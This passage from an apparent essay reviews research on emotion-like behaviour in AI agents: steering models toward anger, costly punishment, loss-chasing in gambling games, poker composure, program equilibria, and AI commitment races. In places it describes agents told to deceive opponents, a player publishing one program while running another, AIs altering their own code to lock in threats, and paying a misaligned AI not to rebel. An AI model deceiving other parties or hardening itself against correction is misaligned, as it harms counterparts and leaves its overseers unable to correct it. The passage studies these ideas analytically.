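Here α sets the strength. Researchers call the method activation steering. Lin and colleagues repeated it for joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise, using about 17,000 scenarios built around seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Some scenarios came from records of the strategy games *Diplomacy* and *StarCraft II*. Another language model wrote the rest, which are about people in ordinary jobs.

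Steering changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable and did not reliably match the effects of the same emotions in people. Some models hardly reacted, and others moved in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues report an obvious difference between positive and negative emotions, but this is not yet evidence of an effect specific to anger, because anger and fear are both unpleasant yet affect people differently.

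It is also uncertain how well the method produced the intended emotion. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked the model to choose a word for its current emotional state from seven options. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer in at most 29 of 88 layers, at a strength of 80, whereas the strengths in the games went no higher than 1.5. For fear, the best result was 7 of 88 layers. Steering a third of the layers at once, as in the games, may work better, but the check did not test this.

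### Paying to punish

People will sometimes pay to punish someone who has treated a stranger unfairly. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. In each round, one player splits 30 points with another, either equally or in his own favour, with 20 to 10 the most unequal split. A third player has 10 points and can pay a set price, between 0 and 9 points, to wipe out the first player's earnings. Every round involves new strangers, so punishing someone cannot get her better treatment later.

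In the main study, 1,017 Chinese adults each played 60 rounds as the third player. Four models then played the same rounds 1,017 times each, taking on the age, gender and personality scores of a different participant each time. Liu and colleagues count these as 4,068 agents, but only four models were tested, so the large number adds little evidence about language models in general. Another 142 adults took part in a second study.

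Before deciding, people and models both reported how pleasant their feelings were and how aroused they felt. These reports don't measure anger specifically, because fear and disgust can also be unpleasant and arousing.

People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the price rose. The models punished far more often, and they treated a split of 16 to 14 almost as severely as one of 20 to 10. Liu and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each decision, then worked out how strongly reported emotion and price pushed the prediction towards punishment (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers):

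| | Reported emotion | Price of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

All four models were less deterred by the price of punishment than people were, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was expensive. Paying 9 points to take 16 from someone makes sense only if a player would give up more than half a point to destroy each of the other's points. A person that hostile to a stranger over a split of 16 to 14 would seem very angry.

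A simpler explanation is that a model has no use for points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models have no real stakes. The people's stakes were also small, since the 10 points in a round were worth only a tenth of a yuan, but people have a lifetime's practice in not wasting money. A model that has learned the rule "punish unfairness" has little reason to weigh it against the loss of points.

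In the second study, Liu and colleagues removed the questions about emotion. Both people and models punished less without them, and the difference was larger in three of the four models than in people. A maths question on the same grid did not raise people's punishment as much, so giving a rating does not fully explain the effect in people. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

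The experiment does show that asking about emotion changes the decision. But a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. After giving a very negative rating, the model may punish because punishment usually follows such a rating in human writing. The experiment cannot rule out this explanation, which does not require an internal state that works like an emotion.

The two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to price than the other two. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond to price differently.

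### Betting on after a loss

Poker players on tilt often keep playing to win their money back. Lee and colleagues, in a paper they revised in 2026, looked for this pattern by having six models play a slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet had a 30 percent chance of winning, and a win paid three times the stake, so each dollar staked lost 10 cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1). The best way to protect the money was to stop immediately.

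When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1 percent of games. When they could bet between $5 and $100, the figure ranged from 5 percent for Gemma-2-9B to 72 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues divide each stake by the money the model has left, which gives the share r that it is risking. Their measure is the average, over all losses followed by another bet, of

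max(0, (next r − r) / r)

A model that never changes its dollar stake still gets a positive score. If it bets $10 out of $100 and loses, its next $10 comes out of $90, so the share rises from 10 to 11.1 percent and the score is 0.11. If it bets $30 each time, the score after the first loss is 0.43. The formula also counts decreases as zero, so they do not offset increases. A player who tossed a coin after every loss to decide whether to double or halve his share would score 0.5.

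After a single loss, models that chose their own stakes increased the share of their balance they bet by 58 percent on average, compared with 10 percent when the stake was fixed. Part of this gap arises because models that could choose usually bet more than the fixed $10, and losing a larger bet shrinks the balance more, so the same stake becomes a larger share of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this effect and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. Tilt after losses would not explain why the models also increased the share by 28 percent after a single win, when repeating the same stake would have lowered it.

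Bigger bets can also cause more bankruptcies by themselves, so Lee and colleagues ran a matched-cap control on three commercial models, with the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to stake the maximum in every round, while the other could stake any amount up to it. At every maximum tested ($10, $30, $50 and $70), the models that could choose went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. They bet less per round, so larger bets cannot be the reason.

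The models went bankrupt more often when they could bet less than the maximum, because they played for longer. With a $70 maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash played 2.9 rounds on average when it had to stake the full amount and went bankrupt in 20 percent of games. When it could choose its stake, it played 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 62 percent. GPT-4o-mini usually refused to bet if the stake had to be $70.

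The prompt also mattered. In the matched-cap games, it included instructions to set a target and maximise reward, a hint about a possible hidden pattern, and the payout and odds. With a plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

Lee and colleagues then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds played | Bankrupt |
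|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model picks again each round, up to $70 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model picks again each round, up to $100 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

Almost all of the increase came when the model could revise its stake. Lee and colleagues infer that the model chases losses when it can do this, but much of the increase may come from not stopping. A gambler who stakes a third of his starting money every round has about a 69 percent chance of losing everything within 15 rounds on this machine. LLaMA staked about $31 on average and played for about 16 rounds, so it could have gone bankrupt in most games without betting more after a loss.

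In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is the best choice. When the models could change their bets, this reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 82 to 47 percent for LLaMA.

In a second game, the models chose between a safe exit and three losing gambles. Asking them to set their own target, which might have helped them decide when to stop, raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent. The models raised their target during play in about half of these games, or in 25 to 37 percent if one counts only targets they stated outright. A poker player's stop-loss rule can fail in the same way. The four commercial models accounted for nearly all of the rise in bankruptcies, and the difference in the two open models was small enough to be chance.

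Lee and colleagues did not measure anger in any of these games, so any loss chasing they found came without evidence of anger. The models' written reasons were mostly about recovering losses or reading meaning into streaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, "I've experienced 3 consecutive losses, which suggests a potential cold streak," a mistake that a calm gambler could also make. All six models were small or are now old, and they differed too much from one another for us to predict confidently how a current model would bet.

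Lee and colleagues also steered the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma. They found a direction in each model's internal state by comparing its state when it bet boldly for its situation with its state when it bet cautiously. Adding this direction raised the model's bets, and removing it lowered them. They built the direction from bets, whereas Lin and colleagues built their anger direction from descriptions of emotional events. Testing whether the anger direction also raises bets would show more about whether anything like anger contributes to a model's gambling.

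### Composure at the poker table

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven leading models play Texas Hold'em against one another for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Each model began every session with $1,000 in chips, and its opponents appeared only as numbered players. One of their nine scores, composure, measures how little a model's style changes after a bad beat.

They describe style by two numbers. V is the proportion of hands a model chooses to play, and A is its number of bets and raises divided by its number of calls. Composure compares both numbers in the seven hands after a bad beat with their usual values:

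composure = 1 − (0.6 × proportional change in V + 0.4 × proportional change in A)

The score cannot fall below zero. Suppose a model usually plays 40 percent of hands but plays 52 percent after bad beats, while A rises from 1.8 to 2.1. V rises by 30 percent and A by about 17 percent, so the composure score is 1 − (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.75.

GPT-5.4 had the highest composure score, 0.89, but all seven models scored within 0.024 of one another. If only V changed, a score of 0.89 would mean that V changed by about 18 percent after bad beats, and the lowest possible score in that range would mean about 22 percent. That difference is too small to rank the models by temperament. Singla and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so we can't say whether 0.89 is calmer than a typical person's score.

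Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, finishing up $15,730 over the 50 sessions, while GPT-5.4 lost $1,060. The composure scores were so close together that something else decided who won, so the result is not evidence that composure is useless.

The formula may also not be measuring tilt. It penalizes playing fewer hands after a loss as much as playing more, although tilted players typically play more. It counts a lost pot as a bad beat if the pot was over $30 and the model had raised before the shared cards appeared. By the end of a session, the compulsory opening bets alone came to $150, so every loss after such a raise counted. Those bets also went up every five hands, and a good player adjusts to that whether or not he has just lost.

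A more serious problem is that the models may have had little information about their bad beats. Human players would probably tilt less too if they forgot each hand after playing it. A model's parameters do not change between hands, so an earlier loss can affect a later decision only through the text the model is given. In Poker Arena, that text covered the current hand, everyone's chips, some playing statistics and the model's own notes. The instructions told models to note opponents' habits and leave out particular hands, pot sizes and chip counts. The text therefore showed a model that it had fewer chips, but usually would not have shown how it lost them.

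The slot machine prompt, by contrast, listed every earlier bet and result, and could add a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses." This may partly explain why the poker experiment found steady play after losses while the slot machine experiment found reckless betting. Giving the poker models a full history of their bad beats would be an easy way to test this.

### Poker programs that ignore the last hand

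The best-known poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, are not language models. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Hold'em, and Pluribus plays against several opponents. Both approximate an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Singla and colleagues trace this work to a method called counterfactual regret minimisation.

A program that uses this method plays against itself an enormous number of times. For each situation, it keeps a running total of how much more it would have won, on average, by always taking some other action there. This total is the action's regret. The program then favours actions with positive regret:

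probability of an action = its regret / sum of all positive regrets

If the regret is 30 for calling, 10 for folding and negative for raising, the program calls three-quarters of the time, folds a quarter of the time and never raises. As it repeats this in a two-player game, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. In the earlier example with $50 in the pot, the player would end up calling half the time.

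A bet that was the best choice on average involves no regret in this sense, even if it loses money. The experienced Finnish players saw their bad beats in much the same way.

The finished strategy depends on the cards, the betting in the current hand and each player's stack. Losing the previous hand can affect it only by changing the stacks. If the stacks are equal and the compulsory bets are unchanged, such a program would score close to 1 for composure over enough hands.

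The disadvantage is that an equilibrium strategy also doesn't adjust to what earlier hands show about an opponent. If the opponent has called too often all evening, the strategy keeps bluffing at the same rate, though bluffing less would earn more. To exploit such an opponent, a player has to use information from past hands, including losing ones, without trying to win back the money lost in them.

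## Can an artificial agent commit itself without anything like anger?

An equilibrium poker program never takes revenge, but a programmer can make an agent retaliate against anyone who cheats it, even at a loss to itself, with one line of code. When a person makes such a threat, others often don't believe it unless they see anger, a contract or proof that the person can't back down. They may not need any of these if they can read an artificial agent's code.

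### How software meets the Predictor

Neal thought that nobody has the technology to simulate a person's thoughts and so predict her choice almost perfectly. Software is routinely simulated this way, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it on a given input beforehand and see what it does. If the program uses no random numbers and the input is exactly the same, the forecast will be right. A company may be able to learn how a rival's purchasing agent bargains by renting the same model and trying out offers on it. An agent that can't distinguish such a trial from the real thing is in the position of Neal's simulated person, so taking one box may be rational even under causal decision theory.

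Two agents may also run the same procedure. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that the agents in a deal often already run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones.

Cruder predictions of an agent's behavior matter too. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars, whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate. If drivers learn that a car always brakes for them, they can safely cut in front of it, much as suppliers can safely cheat the placid shopkeeper.

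### A commitment that others can read

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, asked what happens when players submit computer programs instead of choosing acts. He started from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while someone who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both submit this program:

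If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The programs match, so both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need a second round or a reputation. They don't need evidential or functional decision theory either, because a player's choice of program causes the other program to cooperate or defect.

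The word "otherwise" deters defection here, as a visible temper does among people. Smith leaves Jones's briefcase alone if he can see that Jones would go to court, and each player can see that the other program will punish a defection. An angry person might calm down or reconsider, but the program runs as written once the exchange is over, so its owner is bound. Punishing also improves the program's payoff, since it gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector, whereas the shopkeeper loses a further $200 when he fights.

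In other games, punishment may hurt the punisher. Tennenholtz proved a general theorem in which the programs carry out an agreed plan if they all match, and hold any lone deviator down to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Any plan that gives everyone at least that minimum can then be an equilibrium, so readable code lets players keep an agreement without determining which one they make. Some of these agreements are very unfair. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, where the minimum is 1, Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates 40 percent of the time. She averages 1.2 and he averages 4.2. She would get no more than 1 by deviating, so matching programs can hold her to this bargain.

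Tennenholtz's program is also fragile because it compares the text of two files. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program, which cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it, which it can learn by simulating the opponent. If the opponent is a similar program, it runs its own simulation, and so on until one of the simulations cooperates outright, after which they all cooperate. With a probability of 5 percent, this takes 20 levels on average. A program that always defects gets an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against it, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

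*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead look for a logical proof that the opponent will cooperate, so they can cooperate with programs written differently and never cooperate with a defector.

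All of this assumes that each player runs the code they show. If the others can't check, a player could again bluff by publishing a program that retaliates and running one that doesn't.

### Can language models read a commitment?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and still right 84 percent of the time with every name replaced by a random string.

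That is encouraging, but nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader. The test also checks how a program treats someone who never cheats it, whereas for deterrence a reader needs to know how the program responds to being cheated.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches, showing it the opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds and often wrote defences against the opponent's last program.

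Whether cooperation lasted depended on the game. In a simulated population where successful types multiply, either cooperative or deceptive agents could become dominant and remain so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coloured coins on a grid, plain payoff-maximisers displaced both. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they could rely on the record of play. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reciprocity than about program equilibrium.

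### What models do when told they are alike

Models that can't read each other's code may still have information showing that they tend to choose alike. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the models a reason to cooperate. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that researchers use to measure how closely a model's answers match each theory. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld's team with first finding that more capable models' answers tend to favour evidential decision theory, and cite the same pattern in Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

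Most human decision theorists lean toward the opposite view. The models' preference is weak evidence against that view, because it may come from training rather than better reasoning. A model's opinions may also differ from its choices.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent, and had each play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times at every level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 percent of games when similarity was 80 percent, then it went back to defecting as similarity rose further.

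The models' written reasoning helps explain where they switched. Some treated the score, s, as the chance that the other player would do the same as they did, and most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Then:

Cooperate: s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s

Defect: s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1 = 1

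Cooperating is better once s exceeds 50 percent. A few models instead assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2s and raises the threshold to 75 percent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect.

The cooperation doesn't seem to come from kindness. When Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given, self-interest was important throughout and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent.

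More worryingly, many models disregarded where the score came from. In some games, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score compared the two players' random coin tosses or die rolls. As with the pink calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, this resemblance has no bearing on the choice. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

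Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, five models often gave different answers. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from those answers, the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When the models instead rated each other's similarity after reading the answers and explanations, they gave much higher ratings and averaged 1.62 points. They gained from overestimating only because their partners did too. A cheat could exploit this by supplying a false similarity score, just as a calm person can exploit thieves' fear of angry people by learning to scowl.

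### Building in a disposition

A developer who wanted a model to take one box, or to carry out its threats, would have to give it that disposition and check that it held. Activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal state, might do this with little effort. Braun's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (posted online in February 2026), tested it on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the examples used to find the direction agreed closely. Braun took his questions from a larger collection that also covers one-boxing, but an average over many behaviours can't show whether one-boxing is easy to steer. A developer would need to test that separately, and Braun's results give little reason to assume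 that steering would work.

Training may work better. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to avoid large gambles, hoping that people could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate instead of rebelling. They described the character they wanted, put the description in the prompt of a copy of the model, and trained the original to respond as the copy did. The target was precise. An agent with the utility function

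u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars, values an even chance of $100 at about $38.

Plain statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than procedures beginning with "Whenever". If this holds for retaliation too, a trait resembling a temper might be easier to train into a model than an explicit rule, though avoiding gambles is very different from punishing cheats. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This would be a handicap in an agent meant to deter people, because the benefits of deterrence come later.

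### Agents that plan for the worst

Aryal and colleagues tried to build an agent that takes one box because of how it evaluates its options. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. Their infra-Bayesian agent does this only where it has grounds for the probabilities. Where it has none, it judges each policy by the worst case:

value of a policy = lowest expected reward under any hypothesis still in play

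In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box, and the Predictor, whose accuracy is R, reads this policy. It fills the opaque box with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R), so the agent's average reward is

10 × [p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

The agent's average payoff rises with p, its probability of one-boxing, if 10 × (2R − 1) is greater than 1, where R is the Predictor's accuracy. R must therefore exceed 55 percent. With a 90 percent Predictor, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations, the agent chose the better policy both above and below the 55 percent threshold.

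Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperformed classical decision theories, but they report simulated results only for that agent. They argue, without a simulation, that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes. They accept that an evidential decision theorist would take one and so earn just as much as their agent. The agent already knew the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so there was apparently no uncertainty left for its pessimism to apply to. It took one box because its model let the prediction change with its policy, as FDT does.

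The worst-case rule matters in their other experiments. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The better one pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the worse one with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also occasionally costs the player 1,000. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knew everything:

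| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, but much better than one that was badly wrong about the danger. When most worlds were safe, its caution produced about a hundred times as much regret.

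In a further test, one machine paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second machine, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 on average. The Bayesian agents could do worse because Aryal and colleagues had set each one to treat a single possibility as certain. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that gave all the possibilities equal probability would also have chosen the second machine.

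### A rule, a temper or neither

Suppose the shopkeeper now buys through a software agent. He could give it an explicit rule, such as "retaliate whenever a supplier cheats". He could give it something more like anger, a level that rises with each injury, fades with time and triggers retaliation when it gets high enough. Or he could have it never retaliate.

Some invented figures show how these differ. Let the anger level rise by 1 each time a supplier cheats, halve overnight, trigger retaliation at 1.5 and then return to zero. As before, the shopkeeper loses $100 if he lets a cheat go and $300 if he fights. The table gives his losses over 30 daily deliveries from three kinds of supplier:

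| | Cheats whenever it is safe | Cheats every day regardless | Delivers short by mistake every tenth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | $0 | $9,000 | $900 |
| Anger-like level | $1,500 | $6,000 | $300 |
| Never retaliates | $3,000 | $3,000 | $300 |

The explicit rule is the best deterrent if suppliers can read it, because cheating is never safe. It is also the most expensive when deterrence fails. In the third column, the agent can't tell a mistake from a fraud, so it fights three honest suppliers' errors. The anger-like agent forgives isolated mistakes, but a clever supplier can cheat it every other day, because the level then never rises above about 1.33.

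A programmer could write the anger-like level into a rule, with the same numbers, and publish it. He could also add a clause to the strict rule that excuses a first offence, or one that gives up on suppliers who can't be deterred. So an artificial temper offers nothing in this example that an explicit policy can't copy. A temper becomes a real alternative only when nobody can write down in advance what counts as cheating. A supplier who reads an exact rule can look for something harmful that the rule doesn't cover, whereas a trained disposition to resent bad treatment might cover it. But suppliers, and the shopkeeper himself, would find that disposition harder to predict.

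The accuracy of suppliers' predictions matters as much for an artificial agent as it did for human tempers. By the calculation used earlier for thieves, retaliation saves money only if suppliers predict the agent correctly more than 75 percent of the time. If they were right 88 percent of the time, a retaliating agent would lose $36 per would-be cheat and a passive one would lose $88.

Someone could exploit either retaliating design by provoking it. If the anger-like level also affected how the agent read contracts or judged risks, a supplier could insult the agent before a negotiation, as the men in Gneezy and Imas's duel provoked their rivals. A counter that only triggers retaliation avoids this problem, but anyone who can read its explicit rule knows how to set it off. A supplier could fake a short delivery from a competitor so that the shopkeeper's agent retaliates against an innocent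 firm.

### When both sides are committed

The strict rule looks best when only one side has it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what can happen when everyone wants such a rule. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. These agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, even before thinking carefully about what it is committing to.

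Suppose two agents can split $100, and each may lock in a demand for $60 before seeing what the other has done. If only one does, the other accepts $40. If neither does, they split the money equally, and if both do, they get nothing. When the other agent locks in with probability q, the choices are worth

Lock in: (1 − q) × $60

Wait: q × $40 + (1 − q) × $50

These are equal when q is 20 percent. If both agents lock in that often, they end up with nothing 4 percent of the time and average $48 each, instead of the $50 they would get if neither could commit. They would lose far more if a failed bargain led to a war.

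The danger remains even when both agents mean well. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that commit themselves to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing $100 and one of them can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $33 to the limited agent and $67 to its partner. If each agent prefers the standard that favours it, their demands come to $117, and each sees the other as a bully. They could fight for a long time, like the Hatfields and the McCoys, each believing it was only responding to aggression.

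Kokotajlo calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and notes that such fights are rare among people today, but he gives several reasons why AIs might be different. A person can seldom make a lifelong vow of revenge on a whim, but an AI might do so by altering its code, and others might find its threats more believable. Human anger at least fades, which gives people a chance to stop.

One obvious remedy, letting each agent withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, may fail. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, explains that if others know an agent will back down, they have a reason to make high demands and wait for it to do so.

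The agenda proposes ways to make conflict less destructive without changing what anyone demands. An agent with a renegotiation program bargains exactly as it would without one. If bargaining leads to conflict and the other side has a similar program, both propose a less harmful outcome and accept it if their proposals match. Another method is a surrogate goal. An agent comes to care about something harmless to lose, and gives in to threats against it exactly as often as it would to threats against what it originally cared about. Threateners then lose nothing by targeting the surrogate, and any threat they carry out does less damage.

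Neither method is ready to use. If conflict becomes less harmful, agents may demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out when each side would want to take part. It also worries that AIs or their developers could rule these methods out by making other commitments first.

### Should an agent retaliate at all?

Building agents that never retaliate could avoid much of this, because they couldn't punish an honest mistake or get locked into a feud. Thousands of copies of one retaliating agent may also share a flaw and misjudge the same suppliers, whereas a bad-tempered shopkeeper's mistakes aren't copied by others. And an agent's threats are credible only if nobody can easily cancel them, so its owner would also have trouble stopping it after an error.

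The obvious reply is that others will exploit such an agent. In the table, the supplier who cheats whenever it is safe takes $100 a day from the passive agent. Kokotajlo's bullies would look for agents like this, and an owner who lost money every day would soon replace it with a fiercer one.

But an agent can refuse to be exploited without promising to hurt anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz's program never lowers its own payoff to punish another program. It only declines to cooperate with programs that might take advantage of it. A functional decision theorist who ignores blackmail does not attack the blackmailer either, though he may suffer badly if she carries out her threat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's cooperative agents also limited their losses mostly by defending themselves. The shopkeeper might defend himself by paying only after his agent has checked the goods, or by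 no longer buying from a supplier who cheats.

Outside enforcement can also help. Kundu and colleagues compared similarity scores with other ways of getting models to cooperate, and contracts were among the most effective. The comparison was rough because the experiments used different models. A contract with penalties deters cheating without requiring either agent to carry out its own threat.

Refusal fails against someone who already has what he wanted, such as a supplier who has taken payment in advance and will never need the shopkeeper's business again. If no court will act and no other supplier will hear of it, only the expectation of costly retaliation could have stopped him from cheating. A passive agent should therefore avoid paying in advance, even if that means missing some good deals.
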